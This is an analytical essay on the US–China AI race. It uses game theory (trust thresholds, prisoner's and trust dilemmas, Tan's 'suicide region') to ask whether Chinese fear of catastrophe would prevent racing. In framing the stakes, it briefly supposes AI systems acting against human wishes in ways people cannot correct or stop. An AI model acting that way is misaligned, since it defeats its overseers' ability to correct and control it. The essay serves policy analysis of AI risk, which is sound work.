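# Why a Chinese leadership that fears AI catastrophe might still race

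## The argument that fear of America would make China race

Only the United States and China have well-funded companies at the frontier of AI, and the American companies are ahead. Worry in Washington about losing that lead dates from 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Many Americans have since urged the United States to race, which means developing the most powerful AI as fast as possible and accepting more danger to avoid coming second. The alternative is restraint, or holding back the development of dangerous AI, alone or together with the rival.

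The most common argument for racing is that if America slows down, China won't. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* (2026), Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, attributes this reasoning to the heads of Google's AI work and of Anthropic, and calls it false. Opponents of regulation use the argument too. In 2024 Californians could read on a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that an AI safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A claim can serve a company's interests and still be true, so it is worth examining why China wouldn't slow down.

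According to one argument, Chinese leaders fear an AI catastrophe but will race anyway because they fear American dominance more. Good evidence that they care about the dangers would not undermine this argument, though it would refute the simpler explanation that Beijing does not care. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that if both governments take the risks seriously, they will also see that economic and military predominance is at stake, and that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good.

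As a chain of premises, with the evidence that bears on each, the argument runs:

1. China's leaders fear loss of control, meaning AI systems acting against human wishes in ways people can no longer correct or stop. Speeches, party documents and regulations are the evidence here.
2. They fear American dominance more. What China builds, buys and forbids is a better guide to this than what its officials say, and so is the record of governments that built weapons they were afraid of.
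3. They cannot count on American restraint. This turns on whether each side can check what the other is doing, on whether Washington could convince Beijing that it would not exploit a lead, and on what talks between the two have produced.
4. So they race. Some simple game theory shows how much fear of each kind, and how much doubt about the rival, it takes to get here.
5. So their fear changes nothing for Washington, which should race as well. Whether that is good advice depends on what American policy can do while Chinese fears remain uncertain.

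The last step does not follow from the one before it. If China races because it expects America to race, then American conduct is one cause of Chinese conduct, and Washington cannot treat China's decision to race as fixed. The argument also needs the premise that nothing the United States could credibly do would change what Beijing expects. Aschenbrenner supports this premise by arguing that in a tight race, "breakout" from any agreement would be too easy and the reward for it too large, so no arms control arrangement would hold, at least in the early phase.

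### The security dilemma

This reasoning is much older than AI. The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950 for a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so that both arm although neither wants to attack. Herz argued that when no higher authority keeps the peace, groups that fear attack gather power, which alarms their neighbours into gathering more. The historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at about the same time. *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008) recounts that he saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming their mutual suspicion. The argument that fear would make Beijing race roughly applies Butterfield's pessimism to AI.

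The political scientist Robert Jervis gives the fullest account of the mechanism in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). One of his examples is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, so Germans had reason to feel threatened whatever Britain intended. Good intentions would not have reassured Germany for long, because leaders cannot bind their successors. For the same reason, Beijing would have to consider the next American administration even if it trusted the present one.

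What drives the dilemma hardest, in Jervis's view, is the cost of holding back while the other side does not. A state that can survive being cheated can afford to wait and see. One that a rival could destroy or subjugate has to act on early and ambiguous signs. Jervis illustrates this with the American quarrel over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety would absorb a Soviet lead. Supporters wrote: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The ultimate cost is loss of sovereignty, which weighs more when the two states' ideologies are far apart, and leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, which may differ from the vulnerability they have. (Jervis went on to ask when attack has the edge over defence, and when a rival can tell one from the other.)

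He also reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and favoured building. The memorandum leaves out the case in which neither built one. Anyone who infers "China will race" from "China will race if we do" likewise leaves out the case in which neither side races.

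### Superintelligence and decisive advantage

Those who urge a race think coming second in AI would be much worse than coming second in, say, stealth aircraft. Their reason is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. (Since September 2026 the White House has used "Super Intelligence" much more broadly, as its name for all AI.) They expect superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others and keep doing so.

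Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage, because automated scientists would do decades of weapons research in a few years. He believes the advantage would extend to a rival's nuclear forces, since better sensors would find the submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage the launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

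A lead in AI would put other countries at the leader's mercy only under demanding conditions. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of the case for racing, identifies two. The jump in military power must come very fast, because a gradual one would give other states time to keep up or interfere. It must also defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy its attacker's cities is not at the attacker's mercy.

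James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that AI can meet the nuclear condition. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), argues that a disarming first strike is too complicated to rely on and impossible to rehearse, and that the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, randomised movements, computers cut off from networks, and warheads smuggled into cities in advance. Graylin doubts more generally that intelligence alone can produce new knowledge quickly, because new knowledge requires experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the nuclear deterrent may still work against very powerful AI, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it.

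Fearon's case seems stronger on current evidence, if only because the other side has to assume capabilities that nobody can yet describe. But it does less than one might hope to weaken the argument that fear would make Beijing race. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. If Chinese leaders wrongly thought their deterrent was about to fail, they would be just as frightened as if it really were.

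China's leaders could also respond to a fear of American dominance without racing. Fearon expects a state whose deterrent looks shaky to build more and different nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman add that rivals could keep pace with an American project by stealing from it or, if espionage fails, might be tempted to attack the data centres before the project is finished. So even if China's leaders do fear American dominance above everything else, it takes a further argument to show that they would respond by building superintelligence quickly.

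Believing that AI will give a decisive advantage also raises the fear of losing control of it. Nobody knows how to specify fully the goals a very capable system should have, or how to be sure that it has learned the ones its makers specified. Power might also help a system achieve almost any goal. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they argue that the leap in ability that would make AI decisive is also the one during which methods of control are most likely to fail, and that an AI able to overwhelm any army is the worst one to lose control of. So the two fears in premises 1 and 2 should rise together. Aschenbrenner similarly predicts that governments serious about safety will be serious about predominance. But he concludes that a treaty is hopeless, while Katzke and Futerman conclude that both governments have reason to want one.

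### What Beijing would be afraid of

Some of the best evidence that China has something to fear comes from Americans who want their country to lead in AI. In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority", share the benefits with countries that supported it, and isolate its worst adversaries until they gave up competing. He hoped the result would be an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, so China's ruling Communist Party is unlikely to find the comparison reassuring. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, quotes the passage in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) and says that pursuing the strategy "virtually guarantees" that China will pursue it too.

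The essay of January 2026 is blunter. Amodei wants democracies to be able to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and says that a coalition with predominance in AI could contain them. He also raises, without fully endorsing it, the view that autocracy becomes unacceptable once AI is powerful enough. He has a serious reason, which is his fear of a worldwide AI dictatorship, most likely originating in China. But his proposals pose much the same danger to the Chinese Communist Party as the one he warns Americans about.

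Amodei runs a company and Aschenbrenner wrote as a private citizen, so Beijing might discount both. It is harder to discount the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said it made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single secondhand remark, but it describes the sort of effect one would expect from premise 3. American officials do not all agree on this, though. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent human-level AI "a distraction".

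Published estimates from 2026 put the American lead in months. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimated that the leading American systems were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, but acknowledged that this was uncertain. Anthropic argued that Washington could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in its chip export controls and stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. Graylin describes a closer contest, with Chinese models within 2 or 3% of American ones on benchmarks, and Chinese spending of $50 to 80 billion a year against more than a trillion in America. Neither source is neutral, since Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and Graylin is arguing against the idea of a race. But they mostly measure different things, because Graylin compares current models, while Anthropic's longer-term confidence rests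 on the chips for future ones. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei would produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

This argument depends less on the size of the gap than on whether being ahead helps the leader pull further ahead. Amodei warns of a "runaway advantage", in which the leader's AI designs the next generation of AI and followers never catch up. Two events in November 2026 gave fresh reason to take this seriously. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based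 this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. This is a weaker claim than saying that a runaway has begun, but a worried reader in Beijing may overlook the difference.

An American lead long enough to allow a pause for safety would also give China reason to fear the United States. Aschenbrenner argues that a two-year lead would let the United States stop for six months at a critical moment to get the safety work right, whereas a two-month lead would leave no room to stop at all. Beijing would see those two years as a period in which an unchecked rival could do whatever it liked.

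### Who thinks Chinese fear matters

Chinese concern about AI matters very little to Aschenbrenner. He wants the democracies to build their lead and then use it to enforce safety norms on everyone else, as he thinks happened with nuclear non-proliferation. Anthropic gives Chinese concern some weight. The company supports talks with Chinese AI experts but expects them to achieve the most when America is far ahead, and it notes that Chinese researchers' growing worry has not carried over into practice. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any results from safety evaluations.

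Katzke and Futerman think Chinese fear matters a great deal. They argue that a race could bring war or loss of control, and that even a controlled superintelligence could concentrate so much power that it ended democracy in the country that built it. Each government should therefore prefer to hold back if it could be confident that the other would, which they call a trust dilemma. If they are right, fear on both sides makes a deal possible, but each government still needs a way to check that the other is keeping to it. Tegmark thinks AI developers are much closer to building human-level AI than to controlling it, so no country can win the race and each would forbid uncontrollable systems out of self-interest. A Chinese leadership that agreed with him would not race, whatever it thought of America.

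Graylin objects to an earlier step in the argument. He says China already makes companies submit models for checks before release and holds them liable for harm, and that only one or two of its labs share the American fixation on reaching human-level AI first. If so, premise 2 may fail because Beijing does not much believe in the advantage it is supposed to fear. Aschenbrenner himself wrote in 2024 that the Communist Party had yet to recognise the technology's importance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied the race narrative with Transformer's reporter, calls the contest for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could be self-fulfilling: Chinese leaders who hear often enough that America intends to win permanently may start to plan for that.

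## Working out when a frightened government races

If China's leaders fear both an AI catastrophe and American dominance, whether they race depends on how bad they think each outcome would be, how likely each choice makes it, and how much they trust Washington to hold back. Game theory helps separate these factors and shows what must be true for premise 4 to hold. It treats each government as a single player choosing between restraint and racing, so it ignores the companies, ministries and factions that would really decide.

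### Two games

C ("cooperate") stands for restraint and D ("defect") for racing, with a government's own move listed first. CC is then mutual restraint, and DD is a race. DC means the government races while its rival holds back, and CD means the reverse. Each government scores the four outcomes, and two ways of ranking them matter here.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Racing alone (DC) | Mutual restraint (CC) | Both race (DD) | Holding back alone (CD) |
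| Trust dilemma | Mutual restraint (CC) | Racing alone (DC) | Both race (DD) | Holding back alone (CD) |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Two governments that reason this way will both race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Trust does not prevent this, because a government that knew its rival would hold back would still race in order to win.

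A trust dilemma differs from a prisoner's dilemma only in the order of the top two outcomes. The best reply to racing is still racing, but the best reply to restraint is now restraint. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither government can do better by changing only its own move.

Both rankings put racing against a racing America (DD) above stopping while America races (CD), so a Chinese government would race against a racing America in either game. Washington therefore can't tell from China's racing which game Beijing thinks it is in. It would need to know what Beijing would do if it were sure that America had stopped. The British railway memorandum of 1903 left out the corresponding case.

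### The trust threshold

Let p be the probability, in Beijing's eyes, that America will hold back. Restraint then has an expected score of p × CC + (1 − p) × CD, and racing has one of p × DC + (1 − p) × DD. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, make this comparison for AI companies deciding how careful to be, but the algebra is the same for states. Restraint is the better choice when

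p × (CC − DC) > (1 − p) × (DD − CD)

The left side is what Beijing gains by holding back if America holds back too, and the right side is what it loses if America races, each multiplied by its probability. Solving for p gives the trust threshold, the lowest probability of American restraint at which restraint becomes Beijing's better choice:

trust threshold = (DD − CD) ÷ [(DD − CD) + (CC − DC)]

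For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* includes a standard trust dilemma with scores of 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a race and 0 for holding back alone. The threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), so restraint is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, CC − DC is negative because racing alone scores higher than mutual restraint, so no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice.

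Askell and colleagues list five changes that make cooperation more likely. One is more confidence in the other side. The other four are changes to the scores: mutual restraint becomes more attractive, holding back alone becomes less damaging, racing alone brings less benefit, or a race between both sides looks worse. An American promise not to exploit a lead, if Beijing believed it, would make holding back alone less damaging. Trust and the scores also affect each other. A government has more reason to trust its rival when it sees that the rival would gain little from cheating. Trust can fall as easily as it rises, since a visible loss of trust on one side gives the other side a reason to trust less.

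### How strong the preference for restraint is

Katzke and Futerman give an example of a government that knows the danger of superintelligence and builds it anyway. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The United States considers those outcomes equally bad, so it builds, because that seems less risky. Swapping the two countries gives the argument that fear would make Beijing race.

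However, the 20% reflects trust, since it means Washington is 80% confident that China will hold back. If the worst outcome scores 0, everything else scores 1, and America would certainly get there first if it tried, the trust threshold is 90%, so 80% is not enough. If the chance of losing control were 25%, the threshold would be 75%, and 80% would be enough. The government in this example has slightly too little trust to hold back given the danger it sees, but either its trust or its view of the danger could change.

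Katzke and Futerman illustrate their view of the race as a trust dilemma with a table of scores in which two entries seem to be swapped. Read in the usual way, with the row player's score first, the table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to a state that races alone. Restraint would then be best whatever the rival did, so neither state would need to trust the other. But in their text, a state does better to race if its rival races. They must have meant 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a race and 0 for holding back alone. These scores give a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + 8), so a state does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above one ninth.

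A government with a threshold of one ninth would hold back even if it thought its rival would probably race. But the threshold is that low because mutual restraint scores 10, a number Katzke and Futerman use only as an illustration. They say their analysis would hold even if states only mildly preferred mutual restraint. If mutual restraint scored 2.1, the race would still be a trust dilemma, but the threshold would be 91%. So establishing that the race is a trust dilemma isn't enough to predict whether a government would hold back on little evidence that its rival would do the same, or only if it were nearly certain.

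### How danger turns one game into the other

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when fear of catastrophe changes the game between two countries racing to build AI that could replace people at most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country builds the AI first and receives A, while the other receives a smaller amount, B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount, c, because of the danger this creates.

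A country that accelerates while its rival doesn't improves its chance of coming first by 0.5 − x. That improvement is worth (0.5 − x) × (A − B), the speed bonus. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the bonus is larger than c, and a trust dilemma (which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game) if c is larger. The report's title mentions only the first case.

The trust threshold in this model is the speed bonus divided by the shared cost, c, so fear of catastrophe can greatly reduce the trust a country needs to hold back. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country that stays slow still has a one-in-four chance of winning. The speed bonus is then 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2. With a shared cost of 1, both countries race whatever they believe about each other. With a cost of 4, each holds back if it is at least 50% confident that the other will, and with a cost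 of 20, 10% is enough.

But the size of c, the harm from a catastrophe, does not affect the choice of a country whose rival is certain to race. That country suffers c either way, so accelerating is always better by the amount of the speed bonus. In this model, if Beijing is sure that America will race, it races too, however frightened it is. Likewise, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the point at which a state deploys its AI does not depend on how bad the disaster would be. This is probably the best formal support for the claim that Chinese fear changes nothing.

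But the result depends on the assumption that one reckless country creates all the danger and a second adds none. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries made a catastrophe more likely than one. Suppose the second country's haste lowers both countries' payoffs by an extra amount, e. A country that races against a racing rival then gains the speed bonus but loses e, so it should hold back if e is larger than the bonus.

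In a second version of the model, the two countries choose a pace in every round until one of them succeeds, and they benefit from ordinary AI along the way. Restraint is easier to sustain when success in any one round is unlikely and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime, because a country that cheats can then expect to lose those benefits for many rounds. Near the finish, few rounds are left to lose, so this helps least when the danger is greatest. Another RAND author, Root (2026), is more pessimistic. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. It finds that repeated play, the sudden arrival of "wonder weapons" and the possibility of preemptive strikes all strengthen the incentive to compete, but that conditions for cooperation could appear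 once the model includes existential risks that build up over time.

### Fear of losing and desire to win

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, points out that fear of American dominance, however strong, can't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. The two games differ in what a government would do if its rival held back. In that case there is nobody to lose to, so the badness of losing doesn't affect the government's choice. The choice depends on how much the government would like to win and how much it fears catastrophe.

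In the post's simple model, both sides score 0 if neither builds superintelligence. Winning is as good as losing is bad, and catastrophe is some multiple worse. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a trust dilemma once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that mutual deterrence could not work for AI unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%" (quoted in the post). A 50% threshold would be right only if catastrophe were exactly as bad as winning is good.

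The author concludes that an agreement is feasible, in the game-theoretic sense, once the risk passes the crossover, and that the hard part is verification and assurance. This slightly understates the difficulty, because the trust threshold is 100% at the crossover itself, where racing alone and mutual restraint score the same. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 63% when the risk is 15%, and to 44% when it is 20%. If losing were also three times as bad as winning is good, the threshold at a 20% risk would be 62%. A government that dreads domination therefore needs more trust, but some amount of trust would still be enough.

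Unlike fear, a strong enough desire to dominate others would make Chinese leaders race even against an America that has visibly stopped. One reader of the post suggested that an individual decision-maker might value winning very highly because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age. The author replied that most people in government aren't thinking about that. Still, this kind of motive is the right thing to worry about for anyone who believes that Beijing cannot be reassured. The argument that fear would make Beijing race doesn't address Chinese ambition, and without ambition the game is a trust dilemma.

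### An example for Beijing

The following scores are invented to show how the parts fit together. For Beijing, mutual restraint scores 1 and catastrophe scores 0. Winning scores 1.2, so Beijing prefers it to mutual restraint, but not by much. Being dominated by America scores 0.2, which is terrible but better than catastrophe. If only one side races to build superintelligence, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. If both race, the chance is 40%, and each side wins in half the cases where the world survives.

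| What happens | Calculation | Beijing's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | | 1 |
| Only China races | 80% × 1.2 | 0.96 |
| Both race | 60% × (half of 1.2 + half of 0.2) | 0.42 |
| Only America races | 80% × 0.2 | 0.16 |

If America races, racing scores 0.42 for Beijing and restraint scores 0.16, so Beijing's choice to race isn't close. Racing raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 40%, but it cuts the chance of American domination from 80% to 30% and adds a 30% chance of winning. Beijing races even though these leaders think catastrophe is worse than domination. A government can do more to avoid the outcome it fears less if it has more power to prevent that outcome. Premise 2, that Chinese leaders fear American dominance more, is therefore stronger than the argument needs.

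If America holds back, Beijing scores 0.96 by racing and 1 by holding back, so it slightly prefers to hold back. This is a trust dilemma, but holding back is the better choice only if Beijing is more than about 87% confident that America will do the same (0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.04)). It is hard to imagine Chinese leaders being that confident while the US government's plan for AI opens by describing a race for global dominance.

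Suppose Beijing comes to see AI as more dangerous, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% if one side builds and 60% if both race. If America races, racing still scores higher for Beijing than restraint, by 0.28 to 0.12. But racing alone now scores only 0.72, compared with 1 for mutual restraint, and the threshold falls to 36%. Beijing could therefore hold back even if it thought America was more likely to race than not. Chinese fear of catastrophe may have no visible effect while America races, but it could greatly change what Beijing would do if America offered to stop.

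With these higher risks, restraint would also be better for Beijing, even against a racing America, if being dominated scored more than 0.6. At 0.7, restraint scores 0.42 and racing 0.38. The leadership would then prefer American dominance to a 60% chance of catastrophe. The Chinese Communist Party might never see things that way, but the example shows that "they will race if we race" depends on how bad American dominance would be, as well as on how dangerous AI is.

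### Which results depend on the numbers

The thresholds move a good deal when one score or probability in the first example changes and the others stay the same.

| Change to the first example | Trust threshold |
|---|---|
| No change | 87% |
| Winning scores 1, the same as mutual restraint | 50% |
| Winning scores 1.25 | 100% |
| Being dominated scores 0, the same as catastrophe | 90% |
| Being dominated scores 0.6 | 60% |
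| A second racer adds no danger (20% in either case) | 91% |
| China would win only a quarter of the surviving cases | 73% |

The result depends most on how much Beijing values winning. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is around 20% and mutual restraint scores 1. If winning also scores 1, a 50% chance of American restraint is enough for Beijing to hold back. If winning scores a little over 1.25, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and nothing America does will persuade Beijing to hold back. Nobody could tell from speeches whether a leadership scores winning at 1.2 or 1.3, and the leaders themselves might not know. It would therefore be unwise, at this level of risk, to base a policy on the claim that the race is a prisoner's dilemma or that it isn't. The question is easier at a 40% risk, because winning would have to score more than 1.67 before racing alone became attractive.

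By contrast, making domination as bad as catastrophe raises the threshold by only three percentage points, partly because 87% leaves little room to rise. In the riskier version of the example, the threshold rises more, from 36% to 46%. Whatever numbers the example uses, lowering the score for domination can't produce a prisoner's dilemma, and restraint can be the better reply to a racing America only if a second racer adds danger. If the second racer added none, Beijing would face the same chance of catastrophe whatever it did, and might as well try to win. How much danger the second racer must add does depend on the numbers.

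### Being behind

The examples so far have mostly treated the two countries as equals, but China is behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one country leads. Each country can race or pause, which means moving more slowly to make its work as safe as possible. The winner's AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if that country raced, and no chance if it paused. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys. AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%, but in one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about that bad. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, but the conclusions follow from the algebra.

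In this model, the outcome depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-take-all contest, the paper's formulas imply that both will race if catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Both will pause if it is at least 8.9 times as bad, because each would then pause even if its rival raced. In between, they are in a trust dilemma, where each will pause only if the other does.

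Both figures fall when the prize is smaller, to 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser keeps 30% of what the winner gets. They also fall when a technical lead is less certain to bring victory. Doubts such as James Fearon's about whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent therefore strengthen the case for restraint, provided Chinese leaders share them.

Mutual restraint is harder to achieve when one country is far ahead. If the leader would win nine races out of ten with both going at the same pace, it will pause whatever its rival does once catastrophe is about as bad as winning is good. The follower will join a pause only if catastrophe is at least 3.7 times as bad as winning is good, and will pause while the leader races only if it is 17 times as bad. When the ratio is between 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". In this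 model, a large American lead makes America more willing to pause but China less willing, whereas Anthropic expects talks with China to achieve the most when America is far ahead.

The example for Beijing gives the opposite result. If China would win only a tenth of the cases that avoid catastrophe, instead of half, its trust threshold drops from 87% to 33%, because racing is hardly worth the danger. The results differ because Roussel and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, so a follower that races adds little danger, as it will probably lose. In the example for Beijing, the follower's racing adds danger whoever wins. It isn't clear which assumption is more realistic. A winner with a decisive advantage could shut down the loser's project, but a follower in a hurry might lose control of its AI before anyone had won. Chinese leaders who worried about their own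 laboratories, and not just America's, would have a stronger reason to hold back.

### Guessing what the other side fears

Beijing's threshold depends on its own scores, but how much it trusts America depends on what it thinks America's scores are. The models barely cover this. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for later work. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, but their evidence is mostly open letters, American opinion polls, and safety institutes in countries such as Britain and the United States. We can learn little from it about what Chinese leaders fear, or what they think American leaders fear.

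Suppose Beijing thinks there is a one-in-four chance that Washington would race even if China stopped, because it wants so much to win. Beijing can then be at most 75% confident that Washington will hold back. That is less than the 87% it needs in the first version of the example, so it races. An American government that in fact preferred mutual restraint could foresee this and race as well. Each would be responding sensibly to the other, but they would end up in a race that neither wanted.

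In the more dangerous version, where the threshold is 36%, the same doubt about Washington would not prevent restraint. But Washington also has to trust Beijing, and to do that it needs some idea of how dangerous Beijing thinks AI is. If Chinese leaders are frightened and keep it to themselves, their threshold falls, but American leaders have no more reason than before to expect them to hold back.

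## Judging whether greater danger slows a race already under way

In most of the examples so far, a worse catastrophe made restraint easier to achieve. David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University in Sydney, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026) that this stops being true once a race is under way. He considers two countries that could both deploy superintelligence, and concludes that the severity of a possible catastrophe does not affect when one of them will. If he is right, fear would stop restraining Chinese leaders when the danger was greatest.

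### Why the cost of catastrophe cancels out

In Tan's model, either country can deploy at any moment, and the game ends when one does. Deploying costs I. With probability q the AI is safe, and the first country then gets nearly all of its value, V. If the AI isn't safe, both countries suffer the same loss, D. More time for safety research raises q, though by less and less. If the loser gets nothing, the expected scores are:

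deploying first: q × V − (1 − q) × D − I

letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − q) × D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − q) × D, appears in both lines, so it can't affect which score is higher. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. A country does better by deploying first whenever q × V exceeds I, however large D is.

Suppose the AI is worth 4 units to the country that deploys it first, deploying it costs 1, the AI is 80% likely to be safe, and a catastrophe would do 20 units of damage to each country. Deploying first has an expected value of 3.2 − 4 − 1 = −1.8, and letting the rival go first has an expected value of −4. So the country deploys, although it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed, which has a value of 0. If a catastrophe would do 100 units of damage, the expected values are −17.8 and −20, and deploying first is still better by the same 2.2.

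Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". It begins where being first becomes worth the cost of deploying, at a value of 1.25 in this example. It ends where the AI would be worth the danger even without a rival, at 6.25 if a catastrophe costs 20 and 26.25 if it costs 100, so the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan places Washington and Beijing inside this region today.

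Tan thinks nuclear deterrence works differently. A country that held its fire in the Cold War survived, so the more terrible a war would be, the less attractive a first strike was. But Tan is comparing a nuclear power whose rival also waits with an AI power whose rival doesn't. A government that was certain enemy missiles were about to launch would not have expected to survive by waiting either.

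Tan thinks a limited AI disaster, a sort of Chernobyl, would have little effect unless it led governments to change the payoffs, although some people hope it would frighten them into slowing down. If the disaster convinces governments that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, it raises D, which has cancelled out. It could even speed up the race if each government believes its own AI is the safer one. Suppose Beijing thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and the American one 70%. Going first then cuts the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which raises Beijing's expected payoff by 2 if D is 20. Deploying lowers that payoff by only 1, so Beijing would deploy even an AI that had no other benefit.

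Governments would probably learn more from a real warning shot about how likely a catastrophe is than about how bad it would be. A higher probability of catastrophe weakens the incentive to go first in this model, because a country wins nothing with an AI that fails. If the AI in the first example were only 50% likely to be safe, going first would be better by 1 instead of 2.2, so the country would still deploy.

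### Changing the payoffs

One of Tan's remedies is liability. A country would have to deposit money before deploying its AI, and would lose the deposit if the AI were unsafe. Only the country that deploys can lose the deposit, so this cost doesn't cancel out. The deposit must be 2D, the two countries' combined loss, if countries are to deploy only when the two together expect to gain. Tan accepts that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but thinks a smaller deposit would still help.

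The paper is inconsistent about when the country loses its money. In the equations, the country loses it only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. In the text, the country loses it for deploying without a safety certificate, because nobody could collect after an extinction. That penalty would be certain, so it could be much smaller, and in the example 8 would be enough, compared with 40 under the equations. Either way, the scheme needs an authority that can take money from the United States and China, and there isn't one.

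The other remedy is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example, a share of 44% eliminates the suicide region if the loss from a catastrophe is 20, and a share of 49% does so if the loss is 100. With an equal split, neither country gains by going first. But the loser would have to trust the winner to keep its promise after winning, and a country with a decisive advantage is hard to trust that far.

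If the advantage were less decisive, the loser would keep something even without a treaty. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that it isn't obvious the winner would gain a decisive advantage. When the AI is worth 4, as in the example, a government that expected to keep 35% of that value if it lost would have no reason to go first. But the governments would have to expect the loser to keep that much.

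### When the rival might wait too

Both cases in Tan's comparison end with someone deploying AI today. A country that lets its rival deploy first faces an AI exactly as dangerous as its own would have been, at the same moment. The comparison omits the case where both countries wait, even though in the model, AI becomes safer over time.

Suppose that waiting together would raise the probability that the AI is safe from 80% to 95%, and that each country would then have an even chance of deploying first. Suppose also that a country that deploys now is sure to be first. The scores are then:

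| | Catastrophe costs 20 | Catastrophe costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | −1.8 | −17.8 |
| Wait, and the rival deploys now | −4 | −20 |
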